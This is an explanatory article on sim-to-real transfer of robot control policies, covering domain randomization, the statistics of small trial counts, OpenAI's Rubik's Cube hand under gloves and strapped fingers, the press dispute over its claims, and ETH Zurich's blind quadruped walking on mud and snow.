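# Robot policies that withstood conditions never simulated in training: what the reports show

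## How policies are trained in randomized simulation, and what "never simulated" means

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's controller in simulation and then running it on a physical robot. Roboticists call the controller a policy, and it is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The transfer is zero-shot if the policy runs on the real robot with no further training. Simulation is fast and cheap, and a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without damage.

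Some of these policies have coped with conditions that their simulators did not contain. OpenAI's robot hand kept working with fingers strapped together, and *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) reports that a four-legged robot walked through mud and snow after training only on rigid ground. Readers often merge three claims about such results: that a policy can cope with a condition, how often it does so, and that randomized training is the reason. One honest video can establish that a policy can cope with a condition. Calculating how often it does so requires the total number of attempts, or the total hours or distance. Showing that randomized training is the reason requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to see whether the result depended on it.

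### Training by scored trial and error

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy according to the reward, a numerical score, that its actions earn. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. At each step the policy receives 45 numbers, including the joint angles and speeds, the body's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity and the operator's joystick command. It uses no camera and senses only the robot's own joints and body motion, which is called proprioception. The policy outputs 12 target angles, one per joint. The simulator then computes how the body moves and assigns a reward, which rises when the robot follows the commanded velocity and drops when it slips, falls or strains its motors.

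At first the network's outputs are close to random and the robot collapses. The learning algorithm identifies which actions led to more reward than usual, adjusts the network's weights slightly to make those actions more likely, and repeats. Naik and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated robots in parallel for a total of 250 million steps, which took about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

The target angles do not go straight to the motors. Between policy and motor sits a joint-level feedback loop, the proportional-derivative (PD) controller. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, used this form of it:

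$$\text{torque} = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q$ is the joint's measured angle, $\dot{q}$ its angular speed and $q_{\text{target}}$ the angle the policy requested. The loop behaves like a spring of stiffness $k_p$ that pulls the joint toward its target, with a damper of strength $k_d$. On the four-legged Laikago robot, $k_p$ was 40 newton-metres per radian. During training the policy issued a new target 40 times a second, while the PD loop updated the torque 500 times a second. If mud holds a knee 0.1 radian short of its target, the spring term supplies 4 newton-metres within about 2 milliseconds, before the policy issues another command and regardless of what is holding the leg. Some of the robot's apparent learned skill in mud may therefore come from this loop.

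### Why simulators differ from reality

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces a simulator's errors to physical phenomena it omits, parameters with wrong values, and the division of continuous time into steps. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual simplifications: bodies and joints are perfectly rigid, contact follows simplified friction laws and often happens at single points, motors deliver the requested torque instantly, and the battery's voltage never drops.

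Most of the assumptions about contact in a rigid-ground simulation are false for mud. On simulated rigid ground, the foot stops at the surface, and nothing holds it when it lifts. *Maneuvering on non-Newtonian fluidic terrain* (Godon, Kruusmaa and Ristolainen, 2023) describes how an animal's hoof sinks into mud until it meets something harder or until pressure from the mud balances the animal's weight. *Adaptive Locomotion on Mud through Proprioceptive Sensing of Substrate Properties* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the forces measured with a robotic flipper in mixtures of sand, clay and water. The mud resisted the flipper's entry more strongly with depth, resisted its sideways sweep, and held it back by suction on the way out. Resistance to entry and to sweeping fell steadily as the water content rose by only a few percentage points, from 47.6% to 51.2%.

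Engineers can model soft ground. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MILD*, built a contact model for it because they found that current simulators fail to capture how such surfaces vary over space and time, and they used the model to train a two-legged robot's policy. A real condition is unsimulated if its physical cause was absent from the training simulator, so soft ground is no longer an unsimulated condition for a policy trained this way.

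Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in how well the same policy does in each. A robot in mud can face a large reality gap but have a small performance gap if its behavior does not depend on the details the simulator got wrong.

### Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization varies the simulator's settings during training so that one policy must work across all of them. For a robot with cameras, the settings may include colors and lighting. Varying physical quantities such as mass, friction, motor strength and delay is usually called dynamics randomization. Muratore and colleagues trace the idea of domain randomization to the 1990s, when Jakobi and coworkers added random noise to simulated sensors and motors.

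Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, state the aim as finding the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\mid\pi,\mu}\big[R(\tau)\big]\Big],\qquad R(\tau)=r(s_0,a_0)+r(s_1,a_1)+\dots+r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})$$

In the formula, the robot and its surroundings are in state $s_t$ at step $t$, the policy takes action $a_t$, and the reward is $r(s_t,a_t)$. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in an episode of $T$ steps, and its return $R(\tau)$ is the sum of its rewards. The inner $\mathbb{E}$ averages the return over the trajectories that policy $\pi$ produces in a simulator with settings $\mu$. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages the result over settings drawn from a distribution $\rho$ that the researchers choose.

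The program draws random values for most settings at the start of each episode and keeps them until the episode ends. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 settings for a robot arm that had to push a puck to a target. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter of its default to four times its default, and the puck's friction ranged from 0.1 to 5.

Because $J$ is an average, a policy that falls over in a rare setting can still score well if it does better elsewhere. Settings outside $\rho$ carry no weight. If training draws the friction of the ground from between 0.6 and 1.0, as it did for one of Naik and colleagues' policies, nothing in $J$ rewards good walking at 0.2, and whatever the robot does there is extrapolation. Researchers can widen the ranges, as Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) did for OpenAI's hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, using an algorithm that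 made the randomized environments steadily harder. But wider ranges do not add missing physics. If the simulated ground is rigid, for example, a foot will not sink into it at any friction value. The survey *World Models* (2026) objects that randomization varies parameters inside a fixed physics engine, whose structural assumptions may not match reality.

Random force injection partly avoids the problem. Instead of modeling specific physical effects, the training program applies random forces or torques to the robot, and the policy has to keep the robot balanced whatever the source of the disturbance.

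Peng and colleagues tested the value of randomization by training the same kind of network with and without it. The policy trained with randomization pushed the real puck to the target in 8 of 12 trials, and the one trained without it succeeded in 0 of 10. Xie and colleagues, however, trained policies without dynamics randomization that walked on a real Laikago robot, and one of them trotted while carrying an extra 10 kg. They had chosen soft joint springs and given the policy an estimate of the body's velocity. With other design choices, transfer to the real robot failed, and randomization alone did not fix it. They conclude that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings, so a robot's success in mud is weak evidence for randomization unless someone has also tested a policy trained without it in mud.

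### Memory, teachers and students

A short history of sensor readings can often distinguish mud from firm ground when a single snapshot of joint angles may not, because it shows that the foot met resistance late, the knee lagged behind its target, and the body pitched forward. Some policies keep track of this history with a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, and others take the last second or two of readings as input. Online adaptation means that a policy infers current conditions from its recent history and changes its behavior during use. Peng and colleagues' recurrent policy succeeded in 25 of 28 real trials, compared with 8 of 12 for the policy without memory.

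Learning from histories is hard because the policy must infer the ground conditions while it is still learning to walk. Teacher and student training separates these two tasks. Lee and colleagues first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, using information that only a simulator can supply: the shape of the terrain around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and the random pushes on the body. They then trained a student that received only the previous two seconds of data from the sensors on the real robot. As the student walked in simulation, the program computed the action the teacher would have taken in each state the student reached. Training reduced the squared difference between the two actions, plus the squared difference between the teacher's internal summary of the terrain and the student's reconstruction of it. Only the student runs on the real robot. When Lee and colleagues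 trained a student-type network directly, without a teacher, it failed to learn to balance and walk.

The student can reconstruct only the kinds of information the teacher had, which were slopes, steps, friction and pushes. In mud, it presumably encodes something like a low foothold, a slippery surface or a shove.

### Three meanings of "never simulated"

The phrase covers at least three situations, and mud can produce all of them.

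A setting may lie outside its training range. For example, a thin film of wet mud on concrete lowers friction, but the ground stays rigid and the foot does not sink. The simulator had a friction coefficient, but training never drew one so small. By the definition above, this is not an unsimulated condition, since only the value was new. The same is true of the 10 kg payload that Lee and colleagues fixed to their robot and describe as never simulated, because their simulator included mass but training did not use that value.

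A simulator can omit a condition but include something with similar effects. In ankle-deep sticky mud, the foot slides, then drags as it lifts, and the body lurches. Lee and colleagues' simulator contained no mud, but it varied friction and applied random pushes. A backward tug from suction and a backward push can produce similar readings at the joints and require a similar recovery. "Never simulated" is therefore accurate for the mud itself, but misleading if it suggests that the simulator included nothing with similar effects.

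In other cases, the effect on the robot may resemble nothing in training. In deep mud, a leg sinks to the knee, and pulling it out may take more force than the motors can produce. Random pushes are poor preparation for this, partly because they don't depend on what the robot does, while the force from mud depends on how the robot moves. Liu and colleagues' experiments show how much this matters, although their machine crawled on flippers along a rail rather than walked. With its flippers 3 cm deep, it slipped in the wettest mud and slowed to 2.1 cm per second. At 5 cm deep, it crossed that mud at 5.5 cm per second but struggled to pull free in the driest mud, where it moved at 3.0 cm per second. When it set the depth based on the forces it measured, it averaged at least 5.1 cm per second in every mud tested. A policy trained only on rigid ground has had no chance to learn this trade-off between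 slipping and getting stuck.

Whether a stand-in is close enough is a matter of degree. A reader can't tell from the word "mud" alone which of these situations the robot was in, but could tell from the mud's depth, its water content and the list of randomized settings.

### Reading small trial counts

Trials on real robots are slow and hard on the hardware, so the counts are usually small. Suppose that a robot crosses a mud patch in 2 of 10 attempts. The observed success rate is 20%, but the true rate, the share it would reach over a very long run of similar attempts, could be quite different. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of exactly $k$ successes in $n$ attempts is

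$$\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The exact binomial interval consists of the values of $p$ that do not make the observed count too surprising. Its lower end is the rate at which 2 or more successes in 10 would turn up only 2.5% of the time, which is about 3%. Its upper end is the rate at which 2 or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time, about 56%. The same calculation gives these 95% intervals for other counts:

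| Successes | Observed rate | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |

On a wet vinyl sheet, Naik and colleagues' robot fell in 3 of 10 trials with a policy trained at a single friction value, and in 0 of 10 with a policy trained on a range of values. If the training made no difference, all three falls would still occur with the single-value policy about one time in ten, so the result is only suggestive. On a side slope in a lunar test facility, the robot fell in 9 of 10 trials with a policy trained without randomization and in none with one trained on varied slopes, though with the latter it sometimes stopped halfway. Chance alone would produce that difference in falls about once in 17,000 times. Ten trials per policy can establish a large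 difference between two policies but leave each policy's fall rate uncertain.

Many papers print a ± figure instead of an interval. Peng and colleagues give their recurrent policy's success rate, 25 of 28 runs, as 0.89 ± 0.06, which matches one standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A range of one standard error either side contains the true rate only about two-thirds of the time, and the exact 95% interval runs from 72% to 98%. The formula also gives an error of zero when all runs fail or all succeed. Their result of 0 successes in 10 runs therefore appears as 0.0 ± 0.0, although ten failures don't rule out success.

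For a record with no failures there is a shortcut, the rule of three. Let $p$ now be the failure rate. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound of $p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$. For $n$ above about 30 this is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Thirty mud crossings without a fall are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of 10%, and it takes 300 to bring the bound down to 1%. At $n = 10$ the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. (The table's 31% is higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.)

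A long walk isn't divided into trials, so falls are counted per kilometre or per hour. If falls occur independently at a steady average of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of none in $d$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda d}$. When a robot covers $d$ kilometres without falling, the 95% upper bound on $\lambda$ is therefore about $3/d$. A robot that covers 2 km of muddy trail without falling may still have a true rate as high as 1.5 falls per kilometre. The same calculation works with hours in place of kilometres. If the robot falls once, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and if it falls twice, to about 6.3.

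These calculations assume that the count is complete and that the trials are independent and typical of the condition. Ten crossings of one mud patch are evidence about that patch, and the early crossings churn the ground for later ones. Liu and colleagues remixed and leveled the mud before each trial for this kind of reason, and Naik and colleagues alternated their policies on the wet vinyl so that changes in the surface would not favor either one.

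## OpenAI's robot hand with a glove, strapped fingers and a toy giraffe

In October 2019 OpenAI released a paper, a blog post and several videos about a robot hand that turns the faces of a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI had trained its policy only in simulation. While the real hand worked, the researchers put a rubber glove on it, strapped some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand kept turning the cube, and several news outlets reported that it had solved the puzzle under these conditions. OpenAI published success counts only for trials without these disturbances.

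### The hand and its task

The robot is a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial humanoid hand with 20 joints that the policy controls. It sits in a cage with three cameras and a motion-capture system that tracks the five fingertips. A separate neural network estimates the cube's position and orientation from the camera images. The policy also needs the angle of each of the cube's six faces, which Akkaya and colleagues obtained either from the cameras or from a cube they had fitted with angle sensors and a Bluetooth transmitter.

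Kociemba's solver, an existing program, works out which faces of the Rubik's Cube to turn. At each step, the policy chooses a small movement for every joint of the hand to reach the next goal, which is either a rotation (a quarter turn of the top face) or a flip (bringing a different face to the top). The policy has a recurrent memory and was trained over several months on about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

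### How automatic domain randomization works

Automatic domain randomization starts with no variation and widens the range of each setting as the policy improves, so researchers don't have to choose the ranges by hand.

At first, every simulated cube is 5.7 cm wide, and every other physical setting also has a single value, based on calibration against the real hand. Each value is the starting point for a range, which the program adjusts by testing its ends. The program picks one setting at random, fixes it at the upper or lower end of its current range, draws the other settings from their own ranges, and counts how many goals the policy reaches in an episode. Once it has 240 counts for one end of a range, it averages them. If the average is 20 or more, the program moves that end outward by a small step, and if the average is 10 or less, it moves the end back in. About half of the simulated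 episodes are these tests, and the rest draw every setting from the current ranges. The policy learns from both.

For cube size, one step is about 0.2 mm. By the end of training, the simulated cubes measured from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, so each end of this range had moved outward by a net total of about 50 steps. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

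The researchers measure the overall breadth of the ranges with a quantity they call ADR entropy:

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\left(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of settings, and $\phi_i^{L}$ and $\phi_i^{H}$ are the lower and upper ends of the $i$-th range in the algorithm's internal units. The best cube policy reached 0.479, compared with at most −0.569 for a policy trained with hand-set ranges, so the best policy's ranges were typically about 2.9 times as wide.

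The researchers wanted such a wide range of simulated worlds because a network of limited size can't store a separate solution for each one. They expected it to learn a general procedure for working out which world it is in. That would be online adaptation, which they tested for separately.

### What training contained

The paper's appendix lists many randomized quantities, including the friction of the hand and the cube, the size and position of the hand's parts, the damping and stiffness of its joints, the limits of their movement, and the strength of the motors. The program also delayed the policy's commands, added random noise to them, and simulated backlash, the slack in a motor's drive before it starts to pull.

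To cover effects that the simulator lacked, the researchers added what they call a random network adversary. At the start of each episode the program creates a small neural network with random weights, which stay the same until the episode ends. The network takes in the fingertip positions and the state of the cube, and its output disturbs the hand in two ways. It alters the commands to the joints:

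$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{adversary}}$$

The policy controls a joint fully when $\alpha=0$ and not at all when $\alpha=1$. The network also applies forces and torques to each of the cube's 26 pieces. Automatic domain randomization adjusts the strength of both disturbances during training, and the strength can differ between joints and between pieces. This is random force injection, except that the forces depend on where the fingers and the cube are.

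The team also tried adversaries that learned to make the policy fail, but random networks worked better, as measured by how well the resulting policies did in a different randomized simulation. The researchers credit the random networks' greater diversity. Irpan (2019), a robot-learning researcher who wrote a detailed critique of the project, found this strange and suspected that learned adversaries might just be hard to tune.

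Several of the later disturbances therefore had a counterpart in the simulation. The pairings below are inferences from the list of randomized quantities, and no experiment in the paper tests them on the real hand.

| Disturbance | Nearest thing in training | Missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber glove | Varied friction, finger size, joint damping and stiffness | A loose, stretchy covering |
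| Strapped fingers | Varied joint limits and motor strength, altered commands | Fingers forced to move together |
| Pen and plush giraffe | Forces and torques on every piece of the cube | An outside object touching the hand |
| Blanket | Noise in the estimated cube position, varied lighting and colors | A cloth between the cameras and the cube |

The giraffe test became the best known of these, and it is probably the one that training covered best. A soft toy's push on the cube is hard to distinguish from a push generated by a random network. The straps are further from anything in training because they link the fingers, so moving one drags another with it. A random network might occasionally produce a similar effect by chance.

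The blanket mainly tests the vision network. Simulated fingers often hid parts of the cube during training, so partial blockage was not new. But the listed visual randomizations cover only cameras, lights, materials, colors and image noise. Akkaya and colleagues write in the company's post about the project that vision supplied the cube's position and orientation in these tests. This suggests that the face angles came from the sensor cube, in which case the blanket could not have hidden them.

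### The counted trials

For the counted trials, the researchers drew one scramble at random and used it every time. Each trial began with a solved cube, which the hand had to scramble. Scrambling takes the same kind of movements as solving, and this setup saved people from having to scramble the cube correctly before every trial. The sequence has 43 goals (26 rotations and 17 flips). A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one goal without reaching it, or reached 50 goals, with the sequence running in reverse after the 43rd. The team ran 10 trials per policy and counted 22 goals, including 15 rotations, as half the sequence.

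| Training | Source of face angles | Mean goals reached | Half the sequence | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, 2 weeks | Sensor cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, 2 weeks | Sensor cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensor cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months (best policy) | Sensor cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
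| Same best policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The widely quoted success rates of 60% for half the sequence and 20% for all of it come from the fourth row. In those ten trials the hand reached 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5 goals. The trial with 42 goals stopped one short of the whole sequence, the trial with 21 stopped one short of half, and the two with 22 only just reached half. One goal more or less in those trials could have put the 60% anywhere from 40% to 70%. The 95% binomial intervals are also wide, at 26% to 88% for half the sequence and 3% to 56% for all of it. Both rates apply to one particular scramble.

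When the face angles came from the cameras instead of the sensors, the same policy completed half the sequence in 20% of trials and never completed all of it. The sensors probably helped, because the mean number of goals also fell by more than half without them. The difference in full completions, two with the sensors and none with the cameras, would prove little by itself.

The first two rows are the fairest test of automatic randomization, because the two policies had the same network, computing power and training time. Neither made much progress on the cube. The team also compared them on an easier task, turning a solid block to match one target orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. The policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 consecutive successes and the one with manually set ranges 2.7, again over 10 trials each. The gap is about 2.8 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence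 that the wider ranges helped the policy transfer to an undisturbed hand. OpenAI reported no trials of the policy with manually set ranges using a glove or straps, so the wider ranges may or may not be the reason the hand kept working under those conditions.

### From "multiple" rotations to a solved cube

Akkaya and colleagues "do not quantify these experiments" with the glove, straps, blanket, pen and giraffe, but they report that the policy could still perform "multiple face rotations and cube flips" under all of the conditions. In the caption to the photographs, they make the stronger claim that the policy is robust to every disturbance.

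Akkaya and colleagues make an even stronger claim in the company post, where they write that the robot can perform "most flips and face rotations" under all tested perturbations, "though not at peak performance". Two rotations would justify "multiple", but "most" refers to a share of the total, and neither the paper nor the post gives the number of flips and rotations that the hand attempted. The post's opening paragraph omits the qualification about peak performance and presents the giraffe as an example of a situation the system can handle without having seen it in training. OpenAI tweeted much the same sentence, and the newsletter writer Boykis reproduced the tweet.

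Some press reports said the hand solved the whole puzzle in conditions outside its training. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* reported that it had "successfully solved the cube", and named the glove, the bound fingers and the giraffe. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI uses new simulation technique to teach a robot how to solve* (2019) and HotHardware's *OpenAI Robot Self-Learns To Solve Rubik's Cube With One Hand* made the same claim, and a light-hearted Computer Weekly column, *Plush giraffe perturbation*, said the hand solved the cube despite the giraffe. Other writers stayed closer to the evidence. Futurism described a hand that "continues to work" the cube, and mentioned that the blanket covered it only briefly. The newsletter item *Cube Controversy* likewise said the hand could work the cube while gloved or with two fingers tied.

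The stronger wording was already in SiliconANGLE's story on the day of the announcement, rather than building up as the story passed between outlets. In *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, Liang and Kurenkov write that OpenAI tended to share its work with journalists before most researchers saw it, so that articles could come out on the same day. Outside roboticists had little chance to compare the claims with the paper before the articles appeared.

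A hand that completes most rotations can still fail most solves, because a solve is a long chain of goals. If a gloved hand completed 90% of the flips and rotations it attempted, each attempt were independent, and any failure ended the run, it would get through 43 goals in a row about 1% of the time. Even the undisturbed hand's 20% success rate implies about 96% success per goal. A gloved hand could still have completed a solve if someone had put the cube back after each drop, which the company post mentions as a possibility. But OpenAI did not report a complete solve under any of the disturbances, with or without such help.

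### Disabling a joint in simulation

The test that came closest to measuring the effects of damage was run in simulation. The researchers had the policy perform only flips, up to 50 per trial, and ran 10,000 trials. Each version of the experiment disrupted the trials in a different way after the 10th and 30th flips, by wiping the policy's memory, drawing new values for the physical settings, or immobilizing a randomly chosen joint. For comparison, the team also ran trials with no disruption and with a joint immobilized from the start. They recorded how long each flip took and how likely the policy was to fail at it.

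In undisturbed trials, the average time per flip settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than for the first flip. Some of that gain came from the hand moving the cube out of its random starting position into a better one, not from learning. Wiping the policy's memory is a cleaner test because the hand, the cube and the physics stay the same, so any slowdown must come from the lost memory. After the wipe, failures stayed close to zero, but flips slowed sharply and then sped up again, which shows that the policy was using its recent history to work faster.

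When the program disabled a joint partway through a trial, the failure probability jumped and then declined over the following flips. The policy never quite did as well as in trials where the joint was disabled from the start. The researchers suggest that it may have become locked into what it had already inferred about the hand, or may have had less time to learn about the damage. Even with the joint disabled from the start, the policy never matched its performance with an intact hand. Akkaya and colleagues write in the company post that the time per flip returns to its previous baseline after a perturbation, but this overstates the recovery from a disabled joint.

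The timing figures include only trials that reached all 50 flips. If they had included unfinished trials, those in the hardest simulated worlds would have ended early, and the averages for later flips would have come from easier worlds. Even a policy that couldn't adapt would have seemed to speed up. Using only completed trials keeps the set of worlds constant, but it also means that the recovery times leave out trials in which the hand failed before the 50th flip.

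The failure rates cannot exclude the trials that failed, so a change in which trials remain can distort them. Suppose losing a certain thumb joint usually makes the hand drop the cube, while losing a joint in the little finger rarely matters. The thumb trials would end soon after the damage, and the failure rate among the remaining trials would fall even if the policy had learned nothing. This effect may explain some of the decline in failures after a joint breaks, so the improvement in timing is better evidence of adaptation.

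To test what the policy's memory holds, the researchers also trained a small network to predict from it whether the simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. The network did little better than chance at the start of a trial but was right more than 80% of the time after several seconds of handling. For the cube's mass, which matters less when the hand turns it slowly, accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%. Among policies for the block task, the memory of those trained on wider ranges held more information about size. Accuracy after 4.8 seconds rose from 68% for the narrowest of the four sets of ranges tested to 83% for the widest.

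So the policy adapts during use, at least to quantities that varied in training and, less completely, to a joint that stops moving. The randomized quantities did not include a locked joint, although the adversary could make individual joints respond only partly to their commands. The strapped fingers on the real hand are a harder case than a single locked joint, and OpenAI did not publish flip times or failure rates for them.

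### The 2018 policy on the altered hand

In the clearest counted example of an unplanned change, the policy did much worse. OpenAI trained it for the block task in 2018 with hand-set ranges, and it averaged 18.8 consecutive successes on the real hand. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy on their current setup for the 2019 paper, it averaged 4.0, and the median fell from 13 to 2. With 10 trials each time, the difference is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

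The researchers presume that the policy did worse because both the physical setup and the simulation had changed. Changes to the simulation can explain only the drop in the policy's score in simulated tests, from 43.4 to 33.8. A finished policy runs on the real hand without the simulator, so its worse performance there must come from the equipment or the software that connects the policy to it. In the meantime the team had extended the rubber on the fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist, upgraded the devices that keep the tendons tight, moved cables inside the hand and retuned the limits on motor torque. The paper doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

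None of these hardware changes looks as drastic as a glove or a strap, though more rubber on the fingertips is a little like a partial glove. Yet a policy trained with randomized friction and other physical settings lost almost four-fifths of its performance. Retraining with the old hand-set ranges in the updated simulator did not help, and the retrained policy averaged 2.7. The researchers explain that in 2018 they had tuned the simulation and the ranges by hand to suit the hardware, and that this time they had not. Their best policy with automatic ranges averaged 32.0 on the altered hand, so wider randomization may reduce the need for such tuning. But that policy was trained after the changes, in a simulator recalibrated to the new hand, so its result does not show whether a policy can withstand a later change in its hardware.

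Irpan argues that the project depended heavily on an accurate simulator. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity*, the company's 2018 announcement of the block policy, stressed that training could succeed "without physically-accurate modeling of the world". Irpan points out that the accompanying paper describes fitting 264 parameters of the simulated hand, because the randomized ranges had to center on realistic values. For the cube project, the team added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers and recalibrated their movement. They tested policies trained before and after this change in 10 trials each on the real hand, using a simplified cube with only two movable faces. The earlier policy averaged 4.8 face rotations and the later one 14.3.

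Irpan also objects that randomization can't make up for missing physics, such as magnetism in a simulation of two magnets. The random network adversary partly addresses this, but the calibration result suggests that a gap remained, assuming that both policies trained with it. Irpan concludes that randomization saves some of the work of designing a simulator but requires more computing time.

### The dispute of October 2019

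Critics at the time paid more attention to the word "solve" than to the glove and the giraffe. On Twitter, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked OpenAI's post. According to Wiltz (2019), in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, Marcus objected that a ready-made algorithm chose the moves, that the hand succeeded only 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, that OpenAI had not shown the skill carrying over to other objects, and that both the hand and the cube had special equipment. Marcus called the work impressive and proposed a title about "manipulating" the cube instead. *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, a later essay in The Gradient, repeats the complaint and dates the solving algorithm to 1992.

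The objection about the algorithm is only partly fair. OpenAI's post names Kociemba's algorithm as the method for picking the solution steps, but the promotional video's narration omits it, as Irpan notes. Irpan also thinks the solver hardly matters to roboticists, because the moves are easy to find but hard to carry out with a robot hand.

The sensors matter more, because the post lists the sensor cube among several prototypes but gives the 60% and 20% success rates without connecting them to it. Irpan had assumed from the post that the cameras tracked the cube's faces, and learned only from the paper that the 60% rate relied on the Bluetooth cube. A reader could easily conclude that the hand solves an ordinary cube from a full scramble one time in five, but without the sensors it succeeded in 0 of 10 attempts.

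Marcus made this point too, claiming that the success rate on a full scramble without sensors was zero. Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics team, had already acknowledged that results without the sensors were weaker and blamed the vision system, which he thought the team could improve. He replied "Not true Gary" to the claim of zero. The paper's table supports Marcus for the trials OpenAI reported, since all ten failed. However, ten failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%, and Zaremba may have known of successes outside those trials.

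Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism", and Marcus replied that his points were facts, according to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed has the AI*. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University called the research interesting but objected to "weapons-grade press releases" as the main way of spreading it.

OpenAI's Marcin Andrychowicz told MIT Technology Review that the approach would lead to the widespread adoption of robots. Dmitry Berenson of the University of Michigan disagreed, saying that the block and the cube were isolated tasks that had each needed a huge amount of engineering. The 2018 policy's failure on the altered hand fits Berenson's view, because even the old task needed new work once the hardware changed.

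OpenAI's best reply to suspicions of clever editing was uncut footage. The company post includes a full solve in real time, and Akkaya and colleagues' paper links to uncut footage of the hand solving a randomly scrambled cube. This is good evidence that the hand could complete a solve, but the footage is not from the ten counted trials, and OpenAI did not state how many attempts it took to get it. The glove, straps and giraffe appear in a separate video, which the researchers do not describe as uncut.

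## A blind four-legged robot on mud, snow and vegetation

Lee and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, drove their robots along mountain trails and through creeks, mud, snow and thick vegetation, whereas OpenAI's researchers disturbed their robot hand inside a laboratory cage. The robots were two generations of ANYmal, a four-legged machine with three motors in each leg. They walked blind, using a policy that had no camera or laser scanner and relied on proprioception alone.

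Lee and colleagues report that the policy never failed in their forest trials and had a "zero failure rate" in an underground robotics competition. Their teammates' field report on the competition describes one robot that got stuck on an obstacle and another that could not continue after descending some stairs, so whether the policy failed there depends on what counts as a failure.

### Rigid ground in great variety

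The simulator generated hills, slippery hills, fields of square steps, and staircases. Step heights ranged from 5 to 30 cm, and stair heights from 2 to 20 cm. The friction coefficient averaged 0.7 on most terrain and 0.3 on the slippery hills, and never fell below 0.1. The training program also pushed the robot's body and added noise to the sensor readings. All the ground was rigid, and nothing in the simulator could wrap around a leg.

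Lee and colleagues used an adaptive curriculum, which searches for terrain of medium difficulty. Much of the terrain drawn uniformly from these ranges would have been too hard for a beginner, and a robot that falls at once learns little. At each moment the program checks whether the robot is moving in the commanded direction faster than 0.2 metres per second. A terrain is suitable if the robot manages this between 50% and 90% of the time. For each terrain type the program keeps 10 candidate settings, such as a particular step width and height, and tests the current policy on them. It copies the candidates that most often land in the 50% to 90% band, drops the others, and randomly shifts the copies to neighboring values. As the policy improves, it succeeds too often on easy terrain, so the program selects harder candidates. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization also tied difficulty to performance,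 but it widened its ranges, whereas this method moves a small set of samples within fixed limits.

The policy did not have to discover stepping, because the researchers built in a basic pattern. Each leg has a clock $\phi_i$ that runs through a ground phase and a swing phase, by default 1.25 times a second. The target position for foot $i$ is

$$r_i = F(\phi_i) + \Delta r_i$$

where $F$ is a fixed curve that lifts the foot by 20 cm and lowers it again, and $\Delta r_i$ is the policy's correction. The policy also speeds up or slows down each leg's clock. A geometric calculation converts the foot targets into joint angles, and a PD loop drives the joints toward them. If the policy made no corrections at all, the robot would still step in place. Some of its ability to pull its feet out of mud may come from this built-in lift.

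The corrections depend on a history of recent sensor readings. In simulation, Lee and colleagues compared the student policy, which uses the last two seconds of readings, with versions that used shorter histories. The length of the history made little difference on even slopes, but policies with short histories failed more often on steps, especially when the hind legs reached them. When the simulator pushed the robot sideways with 50 newtons for five seconds, the policy with the full two seconds of readings strayed 35.5% less from its course than one with a single reading.

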